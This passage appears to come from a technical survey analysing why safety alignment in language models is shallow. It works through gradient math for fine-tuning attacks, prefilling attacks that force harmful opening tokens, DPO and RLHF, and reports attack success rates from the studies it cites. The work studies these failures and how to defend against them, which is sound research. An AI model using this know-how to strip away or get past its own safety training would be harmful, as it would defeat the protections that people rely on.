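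Another comparison supports the focus on the first five tokens. With the weak setting of 0.1 at every position, attacks using harmful examples still succeeded in 86.2% of cases. The strong setting of 2 at every position cut that rate to 0.5%, but it also stopped the model from learning useful tasks. Its accuracy on math problems after fine-tuning was 2.1%, compared with 25.5% before fine-tuning and 41.7% with the ordinary loss. Constraining mainly the opening tokens gave an accuracy of 37.4%, a modest loss, and kept most of the protection.

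This is good evidence that fine-tuning attacks work largely through the opening tokens, since constraining those tokens blocked most of the damage. It does not show that later gradients are weak. The later positions were almost unconstrained, so the model may have learned from the harmful answers there and still refused before reaching those positions. The attack success rates come from plain requests, so they do not show what these models would do after a forced harmful opening.

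A fixed window of five tokens also assumes that every refusal starts immediately. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead runs the aligned model and the base model over the aligned model's replies to harmful questions. During fine-tuning, it protects the tokens to which the two models assign the most different probabilities. In principle, this could find the decisive words of a refusal that comes after long reasoning, which a constraint on positions 1 to 5 would miss.

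### An explanation from the geometry of the loss

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain the damage from harmless fine-tuning without referring to token positions. They treat the model's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and fine-tuning as a path through that space. A small move affects safety a lot in a few sensitive directions and hardly at all in most others.

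They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how quickly a model's predictions change as its weights move. For a small move $\Delta\theta$, the loss of safety is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

If only a few directions are sensitive, a random update should barely move the weights along them. In a model with a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, about a millionth of the squared length of a random update would lie in those directions. Fine-tuning on harmless data should then leave the model's safety intact, but it often weakens it.

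Springer and colleagues' answer is that the path bends. Write $g$ for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting point $\theta^*$, $\nabla g$ for the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move, and $t$ for training time (not token position, as elsewhere). For short times the path is

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

Even if $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, the second term can have one. The model then drifts into those directions, and the drift grows with $t^2$. The loss of safety depends on the square of that drift, so it grows at least as fast as $t^4$. Doubling the training time $t$ would multiply this lower bound by 16.

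The proof assumes that the starting model is already optimal at the safety behavior, that the sensitive directions are few and sharp, and that the second term pushes into them by at least some fixed amount. The result holds only up to an unspecified time. It also allows a small initial overlap between $g$ and the sensitive directions, and the resulting term makes the bound uninformative at the very start of training. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable, but their theorem shows this only for models and tasks that meet these conditions.

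Their experiments support some of the premises. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe replies and found that a few directions dominated. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, ranging from harmless to openly harmful, and calculated how much each change in the weights overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap was clearly higher for harmful data and for bad medical or risky financial advice than for most of the harmless sets. But one set of 100 ordinary-looking examples damaged safety without a clearly higher overlap. With LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the weights, overlap did not clearly track harmfulness.

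They did not compute the second term because it required too much computation. The overlap score measures where the weights ended up, so a path that headed toward the sensitive directions from the start would also raise it. The bending of the path, which is the distinctive part of the theory, was therefore not measured, just as GradMag was not measured in Bach and colleagues' paper.

Qi and colleagues' measurements fit the geometric account for harmful examples. Springer and colleagues treat data that directly targets safety as a simpler case, in which the gradient points into the sensitive directions from the start, and an early gradient dominated by refusal openings matches that description. The fit is worse for harmless data. Qi and colleagues found that most of the damage came within the first ten of more than 600 steps, whereas the geometric account describes a path that starts out harmless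 and bends gradually, which should do its damage later. The quartic law is only a lower bound, so fast early damage doesn't refute it. But warmup cut the attack success rate after training on summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%, and on the geometric account a slightly slower start should only delay the drift. Large early updates to the opening tokens explain the results for that dataset better.

### Gradients during safety training itself

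A direct test of Bach and colleagues' claim would need gradient norms by position while a model is learning to refuse. Qi and colleagues measured a model that was losing its refusals or learning an unrelated task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) comes closer in that it records gradient norms while a model trains on safe data. The model, Qwen2.5-14B, trained on risky financial advice, then on safe data, then on the risky advice again. The norm spiked at both switches, around steps 700 and 1,400, and was lower overall in the safe phase. The spikes fit the link between loss and gradient, since each switch gave the model text it had just learned not to expect. But each value covers a whole training step, so the results do not show which positions the gradient came from.

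Lyu and colleagues prove a limit on how much one training step from the base model can change predictions late in a reply. The limit is low because the next token is already predictable there, so the result is not evidence that position has a separate effect.

The test would take little compute. GradMag needs one backward pass for each position of each example, so 100 refusals of 50 tokens would take 5,000 passes. Researchers would train a base model on refusals and record the loss and GradMag together at several points during training. They would then compare gradients at positions with the same loss. If the gradient at position 40 is still much smaller than at position 2 when the model predicts both tokens equally well, Bach and colleagues are right that position matters. If the difference disappears, predictability is enough to explain the weaker gradients.

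Even that would leave out how gradients combine across examples. Most refusals open with the same few phrases, so their gradients at position 1 should point in similar directions. Later tokens vary with the request, so their gradients may partly cancel. In a batch of 64 examples, if gradients of equal length all point the same way, their average has that same length, but if their directions are unrelated, the average is about an eighth as long. The opening tokens could therefore dominate safety training even if GradMag were the same at every position.

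## Why predictable tokens teach the model little

A language model learns most from the tokens in a training example that it predicted badly. Once a refusal has begun, base models predict the rest of it fairly well, so the later tokens should contribute less to training than the opening. The size of this difference can be calculated from the gradient of the loss.

### The gradient at the logits

At one position, write $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ for its probability after the softmax, and $y$ for the correct token, meaning the one in the training example. The loss at that position is

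$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

If $z_i$ rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$. The first term falls at a rate of 1 if $i$ is the correct token and otherwise doesn't change. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. This list of zeros with a single 1 is the one-hot target, and the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus that target. Gradient descent moves the logits the opposite way, so it raises the correct token and lowers every other token in proportion to its current probability.

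In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probabilities for the next word after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". If the correct word is "all", the gradient is (−0.56, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08), which has magnitude 0.67. If the correct word is "that", the gradient is (0.44, 0.33, 0.15, −0.92), which has magnitude 1.08.

The length depends mostly on the probability of the correct token. That token contributes $1-p_y$, and the other tokens share the same amount. If thousands of tokens share it, they add almost nothing, and the length is close to $1-p_y$. If a single wrong token holds all of it, the length is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$. The length always lies between these two values.

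| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Length of the logit gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 to 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 to 0.0141 |

A token's loss has no upper limit, but the norm of its gradient with respect to the logits never exceeds 1.41. Lowering the correct token's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the loss and almost nothing to the gradient. Plots of loss by position therefore exaggerate how much more the badly predicted opening tokens contribute to the gradient than later tokens do.

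The weights receive this gradient through the rest of the network. Write $J_t$ for the logit Jacobian at position $t$, a table of the rates at which each logit changes as each weight changes, and $e_y$ for the one-hot target. By the chain rule, the per-token gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_t = J_t^{\top}(p - e_y)$$

If the size of $J_t$ is at most some constant $C$, the per-token gradient is at most $\sqrt{2}\,C\,(1-p_y)$. Later gradients could therefore be weak for two reasons. Predictability weakens them by shrinking $p - e_y$. If position itself weakens them, as Bach and colleagues argue, it must do so by changing $J_t$.

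### Autoregressive consistency as a formal property

Lyu and colleagues turn predictability into a theory of shallow alignment. Autoregressive consistency is a model's tendency to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken. Their formal version is much stronger than this description. A base model has the property on a dataset if, for every text in it and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$:

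$$p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

Their standard example is computer code, where syntax often leaves only one sensible next token. They then assume the same holds for safety data, both refusals and harmful answers.

Any model satisfies the definition if $t_c$ is set to the length of the reply. The definition is informative only when $t_c$ is small compared with that length and $\epsilon$ is also small, so their values matter more than whether the property holds.

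The proof starts from the softmax Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each token's probability changes as each logit rises. Its entries are $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_i p_j$ elsewhere. When one token has nearly all the probability, every entry is close to zero, so a small change to the logits hardly affects the prediction. To measure the table's size, Lyu and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With $A$ for the table, they show that

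$$\|A\|_F^2 \le 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \le 1 - p_y^2 < 2\epsilon$$

The first step uses the fact that the eigenvalues of $A$ lie between 0 and 1. The last uses $p_y > 1-\epsilon$.

They then assume that the size of the logit Jacobian is at most $C$. This limits the gradient of a late token's predicted probabilities to $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The loss is a logarithm, so its gradient also has the token's probability in the denominator, which gives a limit per late token of

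$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

For supervised fine-tuning, the combined gradient of all late tokens is at most this number times the count of late positions. DPO has a similar limit because its gradient is a weighted difference between the gradients of the refusal and the harmful reply, and Lyu and colleagues assume that the base model continues both confidently. They conclude that most of the gradient comes from the early positions under either method.

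### The theorem for many steps

A result about a single training step from the base model is weak evidence about the finished model, because each step changes the predictions that the argument relies on. Lyu and colleagues extend the result to $K$ steps of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$. They assume autoregressive consistency at the start, with tolerance $\epsilon_0$, and that throughout training the logit Jacobian at late positions stays bounded by $C$, the second derivative of the late predictions by $B$, and the gradient of the whole loss by $G$.

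After each step, the late tokens may be slightly less predictable than before. With $d_k$ for the distance that the weights move in step $k$, which is the step size times the length of the loss gradient, the proof tracks this with a sequence of tolerances:

$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \epsilon_k + C\,d_k\sqrt{2\epsilon_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}B\,d_k^2$$

The middle term is the most that a step can change a late prediction to first order, and the last term covers the curvature. If $\epsilon_k$ is small, the middle term is small too, so the next step also has little effect at late positions. The argument repeats up to step $K$. To keep the final change within a chosen tolerance $\tau$, the theorem requires

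$$\eta \le \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_0 + \tau} - \sqrt{\epsilon_0}}{\alpha K G}, \qquad \alpha = \max\left\{\frac{C}{\sqrt 2}, \sqrt{\frac{B}{2}}\right\}$$

Under these conditions, the aligned model's late predictions stay within $\tau$ of the base model's. The paper's definition of shallow alignment also requires that the model has learned the right opening. Lyu and colleagues assume this without proof.

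### Measured probabilities are too low for the bound

The theory assumes that next-token probabilities are close to 1 for later tokens, but the probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured for two Llama base models leveled off far lower. They discuss values of around 0.5 and say the results support a "soft" version of the assumption.

At a probability of 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the limit per late token is $2C$. But no token's gradient can exceed $1.41C$, however badly the model predicts the token, so this limit excludes nothing. Lyu and colleagues' limit of $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ on the softmax Jacobian has the same problem. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the Jacobian's operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in the logits, never exceeds 1/2. The Frobenius norm can be larger than the operator norm, but it never exceeds 1/2 either. With $s =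 \sum_i p_i^2$, the square of the Frobenius norm is $s - 2\sum_i p_i^3 + s^2$. Since $\sum_i p_i^3$ is at least $s^2$, this is at most $s - s^2$, which never exceeds 1/4. The limit of $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is therefore informative only when it is below 1/2, which requires a probability above 0.875.

The exact logit gradient gives a more useful estimate. The upper and lower limits on its length are proportional to $1-p_y$, so an average probability of 0.5 means an average length between 0.50 and 0.71, however much individual tokens vary. An opening token with probability 0.1 has a length between 0.90 and 1.27, so predictability makes the logit gradient about 1.3 to 2.5 times smaller at later tokens. This difference is much too small to explain by itself why the aligned model matches the base model so closely later in a reply.

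The average logit gradient after a given context is $p - q$, where $p$ is the model's predicted distribution and $q$ is how often each token follows that context in the data. A base model whose predictions match those frequencies has nothing to learn there, even if no single token is very probable. For example, suppose half the refusals in a dataset continue "I cannot" with "help" and half with "assist", and the base model gives each word a probability of 0.5. Each example produces a logit gradient of length 0.71, but the gradients for the two words point in opposite directions, so their average is zero.

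The question for later refusal tokens is therefore whether the base model already continues refusals as the training data do. It probably matches their meaning better than their wording. Qi and colleagues quote a 325-token reply that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave to a request about breaking into a house, and the reply mentions the model's "programming". A base model is unlikely to write that way unprompted, so safety training can still teach it something about the style of later tokens. Lyu and colleagues' averages cannot separate such differences in style from ordinary variety in wording.

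### Small gradients can add up

Late tokens can matter even at high probabilities because there are so many of them. In a refusal of 325 tokens with $t_c = 5$, there are 320 late positions. If the base model gives each late token a probability of 0.99, Lyu and colleagues' upper limit is about $0.143C$ per token, or $46C$ in total. The five opening tokens can contribute at most $7.1C$. The proof gives an upper limit on the late part but no lower limit on the early part, so it does not show that the early part is larger.

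The exact formula gives a tighter bound because the logit gradient shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$ instead of its square root. It limits each late token to $0.0141C$ and all 320 to $4.5C$. The total assumes every late gradient points the same way. If the directions were unrelated, the combined length would be about $0.25C$, and the opening would easily dominate.

At the measured probability of around 0.5, the opening's gradient no longer dominates, even if the late gradients point in unrelated directions. If the logits responded with strength $C$ at every position, 320 such gradients would add up to between $9C$ and $13C$. The opening could still dominate over a whole batch, because refusals share their first words and differ later, but that depends on the training data and is not part of the theorem.

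### The step-size condition limits movement in advance

The condition on $\eta$ is the theorem's weakest point. Training takes $K$ steps, each of which changes the weights by at most $\eta G$, so the condition limits their total change. Doubling the number of steps halves the largest permitted $\eta$. The theorem's conclusion that the late predictions barely change is therefore unsurprising, because the weights have hardly moved.

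The same limit would keep the model from learning to refuse. Suppose $\epsilon_0$ is 0.01 and the tolerance $\tau$ is 0.1. The weights can then move a distance of at most $0.33/C$. If $C$ also limits the logit Jacobian at the opening tokens, the logit vector at each of those tokens can move at most 0.33. By Nair's result, the probabilities change by at most half of that, or 0.16. A refusal opening that starts with a probability of 0.1 could therefore reach at most 0.26, far below the near-certain refusals of real aligned models.

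Lyu and colleagues assume the limit $C$ only at late positions, so the opening logits could be much more sensitive to the weights. That would let the model learn its opening while changing little later. But then much of the gap between early and late learning would come from this difference in sensitivity, which the theorem doesn't explain.

The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent. In their fine-tuning experiments, Lyu and colleagues used AdamW, a standard optimizer that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. A weight with a consistently small gradient can change about as fast as one with a large gradient, so small gradients at late tokens do not guarantee small changes there.

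The proof therefore shows that a small enough amount of training leaves confident late predictions nearly unchanged, but it does not show that actual safety training is small enough, or the late predictions confident enough, for this result to apply.

### Supervised refusals contain no harmful contexts

Predictability explains why the later tokens of a refusal might teach little, but it does not explain why a model fails to recover from a harmful opening, because ordinary supervised refusals never begin with one.

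The supervised loss for a refusal $r$ contains only terms of the form $-\log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$, where the context is a harmful request $x$ and the correct beginning of a refusal. If a dataset has 256 refusals of 325 tokens, it has 83,200 such terms, and none of them trains the model to predict a token that follows a harmful opening. Even if every later refusal token were hard to predict and produced a large gradient, the model would learn more about writing refusals but get no direct training on breaking off a harmful answer it has started.

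The model would learn a lot from the missing examples, in which a reply starts to comply and then refuses. Suppose the request is about embezzling money, the reply so far is "Start by creating fake", and the model gives "I", the first word of a refusal, a probability of 0.001. A training example that continues with "I cannot" has a logit gradient of about 1 or more at that word, close to the maximum. The same would hold after 5 or 50 tokens of harmful text, provided the refusal was still that unlikely. The weak learning from later tokens of an ordinary refusal therefore does not extend to a late switch from compliance to refusal.

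Training on refusals could still affect harmful contexts indirectly, because all positions share the same weights. One comparison by Lyu and colleagues suggests that little carries over. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests with plain refusals, and in a second run placed the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer before each of the same refusals. Both runs also included ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. When an attacker forced replies to begin with 25 harmful tokens, the attack succeeded in 75.3% of cases after the first run and 3.8% after the second. Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, so some of the 75.3% may be useless or irrelevant answers.

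They also use autoregressive consistency to predict that inserting a harmful span in the middle of a refusal can redirect the reply. Ordinary refusals don't contain this context either.

### DPO can be satisfied by the first token

DPO does include harmful contexts, but it has a different weakness, which comes from the way its loss treats each pair of replies as a whole. Write $M$ for the margin, the amount by which training has raised the log probability of the refusal $y^{+}$, minus the amount by which it has raised that of the harmful reply $y^{-}$. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, the single weight that all tokens of the pair share is $\sigma(-\beta M)$:

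$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta M)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^{+} \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The loss does not depend on which positions supply the margin, so a model can get the whole margin by making only the first token of the harmful reply very unlikely. The later harmful tokens then keep the probabilities the base model gave them, but the shared weight still falls for them too.

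The margin is measured in nats, the units of natural logarithms, so a 10-nat margin from one token makes that token $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times less probable. Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for one summarization task. The table gives the shared weight for both values of $\beta$ if the first harmful token supplies the entire margin.

| Margin (nats) | First harmful token becomes less probable by a factor of | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.5 |
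|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.38 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.27 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 490 million | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| 40 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.018 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 40 nats reduces the weight at every position to about 0.018, less than a twentieth of its starting value. But producing that margin at a single token requires an extreme change. A more modest margin of 10 nats leaves the weight at more than half its starting value. With $\beta = 0.5$, a single token can shrink the weight much more easily, because a margin of 8 nats, or a factor of about 3,000, is enough to bring it down to 0.018.

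*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about refusals. It treats a whole reply as a single choice, ignoring token positions, and shows that the effective learning rate falls roughly in proportion to $e^{-\beta M}$ as the refusal gets further ahead of the harmful reply. The experiments use $\beta = 0.5$. Training stops reinforcing the refusal once it is far enough ahead, even if the refusal is still unlikely in absolute terms.

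Removing the weight does not solve the problem. Rafailov and colleagues tested a method without it, which only raises the probability of preferred replies and lowers that of rejected ones. On summarization, the resulting model often repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

The logit gradient also suggests why training would mostly suppress the opening of a rejected reply. Training lowers the log probability of each token in that reply, and the gradient has the same length as before, between $1-p$ and $1.41(1-p)$. If the base model continues a harmful answer with a token of probability 0.99, the gradient for that token has a length of at most 0.0141, so training does little to correct harmful continuations the model is confident in. A first token with a probability of 0.2 has a gradient length of at least 0.8, which grows as the token becomes rarer and shrinks only when the shared weight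 does.

Zhao and colleagues made measurements that fit this account. They compared the predictions of several trained models with those of the original model at each token position in their training data. DPO and negative preference optimization, a method that trains only against the harmful reply, had mainly changed the predictions for the first few tokens. Supervised training on refusals that follow harmful openings had changed the predictions more, and more evenly along the reply.

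Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found something similar in general preference data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of replies cut to a fraction of their length, then had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a standard baseline model. The length-adjusted win rate was 21.5% without DPO, 24.9% after training on full replies, 25.2% on the first half, 24.9% on the first 40% and 21.1% on the first quarter. Training on the first 40% gave the full benefit but training on the first quarter gave none, so the useful signal extended well beyond a few opening tokens. In a related test with human-written replies, a reward model trained on the first halves was about as accurate as one trained on whole replies, so the pattern is not just a side effect of training on model-written text.

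However, Kumar and colleagues found an average drop of 3.3 nats per unsafe token after standard DPO, which adds up to about 270 nats between positions 20 and 100. That is far more than the 40 nats in the example above, so DPO did not rely on the first token alone. The shortcut is possible in any model trained with DPO, but its extent depends on $\beta$, the data and the starting point.

Suppressing later harmful tokens does not by itself teach the model to refuse, because the lost probability can go to other harmful tokens. Suppose that after "Start by creating fake" a model gives "invoices" a probability of 0.6, "receipts" 0.3 and "I", which could begin a refusal, 0.001, and that the rejected reply continues with "invoices". If a training step changed the logits directly, it would lower the logit of "invoices" by 0.4 and raise those of "receipts" by 0.3 and "I" by 0.001, so almost all of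 the lost probability would go to "receipts", another harmful word. Once "invoices" has fallen to 0.05 and "receipts" has risen to 0.9, further steps against "invoices" make "I" less probable, because the logit of "receipts" rises much more.

Zhao and colleagues observed this outcome in a model trained with DPO. After a harmful opening, it gave the tokens of a refusal an even lower probability than the original model did. They think this gap explains most of the difference in robustness between DPO and supervised training on such openings.

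## Why reinforcement learning gives little reason to recover after a bad start

Supervised refusals contain no harmful contexts, but reinforcement learning could supply them, because the model writes its own training replies and some may start badly. A reply that begins to comply and then stops should score better than one that carries on, and the model could learn from the difference. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) derives mathematically, without experiments, how much of this signal reaches each token.

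### Expected harm, token by token

Young assumes a harm score, $\text{Harm}(y)$, that gives every complete reply a number from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful. Training minimizes

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[\text{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly harm counts against the cost of moving away from the base model. This is the RLHF objective with the harm score as a negative reward, the base model as the reference, and $\lambda = 1/\beta$.

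The main quantity in the analysis is the expected harm given the tokens so far:

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t]$$

The expected harm $h_t$ is the average harm score over all the ways the model might finish the reply after its first $t$ tokens. Before the first token, $h_0$ is the model's average harm, and after the last token, $h_T$ is the score of the finished reply.

Suppose a model writes a reply of two tokens. With the first token, it complies with probability 0.1 and otherwise refuses. If it complies, the second token makes the reply harmful with probability 0.9, and a refusal is never harmful. Expected harm is 0.09 before the first token, 0.9 after the model complies, and 0 after it refuses.

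Expected harm is a martingale, which means that its average next value always equals its current value. Here, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.09. The current value already allows for everything that might come next, so it changes only when a token makes the outcome more or less likely than before. Young calls the change at position $t$ the innovation, $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, and defines harm information as its mean square:

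$$I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$$

At the first token, expected harm rises by 0.81 with probability 0.1 and falls by 0.09 with probability 0.9, so $I_1$ = 0.1 × 0.81² + 0.9 × 0.09² = 0.0729. At the second token, expected harm can change only if the model complied at the first. It then rises by 0.1 with probability 0.9 or falls by 0.9 with probability 0.1, so the mean squared change is 0.09. Only a tenth of replies comply at the first token, so $I_2$ = 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009.

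Innovations at different positions are uncorrelated, so the harm information summed over all positions equals the variance of the final score. In the example, the total is 0.0819, and the first token accounts for 89% of it.

### The gradient as a covariance

In reinforcement learning a single score applies to the whole reply, so each token initially shares the credit or blame for it. Young proves which part of that credit remains on average:

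$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance is over the possible next tokens, and $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen token more probable.

The proof splits the harm score into its average plus the innovations at every position. An innovation from before position $t$ has the same value whichever token is chosen at $t$, so it adds nothing to that token's average gradient, because the probabilities of the options must sum to one. Innovations after position $t$ average to zero by the martingale property. Only the innovation at position $t$ remains, so a token's average gradient depends only on how much the choice of that token changes expected harm.

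This cancellation holds only on average. A single sampled reply still affects the update at all its tokens, so with a limited number of samples, the update at later positions is noise rather than exactly zero.

Young then defines the harm horizon as the smallest position $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens determine the harm score of the whole reply. Equivalently, harm information is zero at every later position. The zero-gradient theorem follows because, beyond the horizon, $h_t$ is the same whichever token comes next. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so those positions contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm. If each position had its own parameters, only the KL penalty would still affect the later ones, pulling their predictions back toward the base model.

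Most real replies have no sharp horizon, so Young also proves a limit for the general case. With $G_t$ for the contribution of position $t$ to the gradient and $\bar F$ for an upper limit on how sensitive the predictions are to the weights,

$$\|G_t\|^2 \le \bar F\, I_t$$

A position with a hundredth of the harm information has at most a tenth of the maximum gradient. At the end of training, the per-token KL divergence from the base model is at most proportional to $\lambda^2 I_t$.

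The result only sets an upper limit on KL divergence, which is weaker than Young's reading that KL divergence "tracks" harm information. A position with little harm information must stay close to the base model, but one with a lot may or may not move away from it. The proof also assumes that $\lambda$ is small, so that training moves the model only slightly. Real safety training is much stronger and can turn a model that usually complies into one that almost never does.

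### Settled harm and unsampled harm

A position can have little harm information because its token barely affects harm, or because the model rarely samples the responses in which it does. Suppose that training cuts the probability of compliance in the example from 0.1 to 0.001 and does not change what the model does after complying. Harm information at the second token falls from 0.009 to 0.00009 because the model hardly ever samples a bad start. Yet a model that has complied still goes on to cause harm 90% of the time, and recovering would reduce harm as much as before.

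Now suppose the scorer counts any compliance as fully harmful, whatever follows. The first token then determines the score, so recovering earns no extra reward, no matter how often the model gets the chance to practice it.

| Case | Harm information, token 1 | Harm information, token 2 | Variance of harm at token 2 after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance has probability 0.1 | 0.0729 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
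| Compliance has probability 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.00009 | 0.09 |
| Compliance has probability 0.1 and always counts as harmful | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

If models fail to recover only because bad starts are rare in training, developers can begin some training replies with harmful text and keep the same reward. If the reward doesn't depend on what follows a bad start, the model learns nothing about recovery from this practice, and developers have to change the reward.

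Perfect training would also produce different models in the two cases. In the exact solution that DPO starts from, the best possible model multiplies each reply's base probability by $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}$ and rescales. With $\lambda = 5$ and the original probabilities, this model complies in 1.2% of replies, and after complying it causes harm 6% of the time instead of 90%. The opening's rarity doesn't affect the second figure, because it cancels out in comparisons between continuations of the same opening. If every compliance counts as harmful, the best possible model continues a bad start exactly as the base model does.

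Young argues that shallow alignment is optimal under standard objectives "regardless of optimization quality". This is right when the opening of a response determines its harm score. When bad starts are rare but still possible, the optimal model recovers from them, and shallowness comes from the path that training takes. Suppose a model chooses whether to comply and then whether to produce harm, each choice has its own logit, and gradient descent takes small steps to reduce expected harm alone. By the time the probability of compliance falls to 0.001, the probability of harm after compliance has fallen only from 0.90 to 0.83, and the remaining gradient is tiny.

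Young averages KL divergence over replies that the model itself writes, while Qi and colleagues measured it along prepared harmful answers. In the optimal model above, the divergence at the second token is about 1.96 after a compliant first token but 0.02 averaged over the model's own replies. Young's average can therefore be low even when the model has changed a lot in harmful contexts, so the theorem does not fully explain the measured curve unless the earlier tokens have already settled whether the reply is harmful.

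Qi and colleagues had already proposed the sampling explanation for RLHF but did not test it. They noted that a model that always opens with a refusal "can hardly receive any penalty" for taking this shortcut.

Reinforcement learning that makes models more harmful also appears to reinforce only behavior they already produce. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter base models in an environment that can teach harmful exploitation. Both learned it to a high degree, while some safety-trained chat models of the same size learned little or none. The paper attributes this to safety training, which had made the harmful behavior rare and so left little to reinforce. If so, a safety-trained model would also rarely begin a harmful response during training, and would get little practice at recovering from one.

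Recovery can also be rare. If the model in the example recovered from compliance once in a thousand times instead of once in ten, the variance of harm after compliance would fall from 0.09 to 0.001, and the model would learn little even from frequent bad starts.

### A test that changes only the starting point

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the sampling explanation in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They trained two reasoning models in two versions, using the same prompts and the same reinforcement learning algorithm. In one version, the model wrote all its own reasoning. In the other, about half of the safety prompts came with reasoning that another model had started in the wrong direction, and the trained model had to continue it. The reward depended only on the final answer.

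They then tested both versions on 313 harmful requests, with and without a flawed start to the reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged safe.

| | Llama-8B, plain | Llama-8B, flawed start | Qwen-14B, plain | Qwen-14B, flawed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 45.1 | 68.7 | 49.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8 | 79.2 | 99.0 | 80.5 |
| With flawed starts in training | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

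After ordinary training, the models were almost always safe on plain requests but still failed about a fifth of the time after a flawed start. Practice at recovering from flawed reasoning removed nearly all of those failures without any change to the reward. In a control where the supplied reasoning was safe, safety scores were lower than with ordinary training, so supplying reasoning was not enough to produce the benefit. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model in the control could earn its reward by following the safe reasoning, without correcting anything.

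Ordinary training also raised the Llama model's score after a flawed start from 45.1 to 79.2. This model answered 42% of plain requests unsafely before training, so it probably produced many bad starts early on and could learn from them. Shared weights may also explain part of the gain. Ordinary training leveled off at a lower score on the tests with flawed starts, as one would expect if the model produced fewer bad starts to learn from as it improved.

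The algorithm samples a group of replies to each prompt, compares their rewards with the group's average, and discards the prompt if all the replies are good or all are bad. If each reply has a 0.001 probability of starting to comply, about 98% of groups of 16 would contain no such reply, and so would provide no signal about recovering from a bad start.

This experiment can't show how often the start of an ordinary reply determines whether the whole reply is judged harmful. A flawed start to the reasoning doesn't lower the model's score if the final answer is safe, so recovery is always worthwhile. Harmful text in an ordinary reply stays in the reply and may lower the score even if the model recovers.

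The choice of reward affects recovery even in reasoning models. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model rewarded only for safe final answers scored 57.8 for safety awareness in its reasoning after an adversarial start. Rewarding the model for recognizing harmful intent raised this score to 71.6, but its score for safe final answers fell from 99.4 to 93.3.

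### How early preference data settle the score

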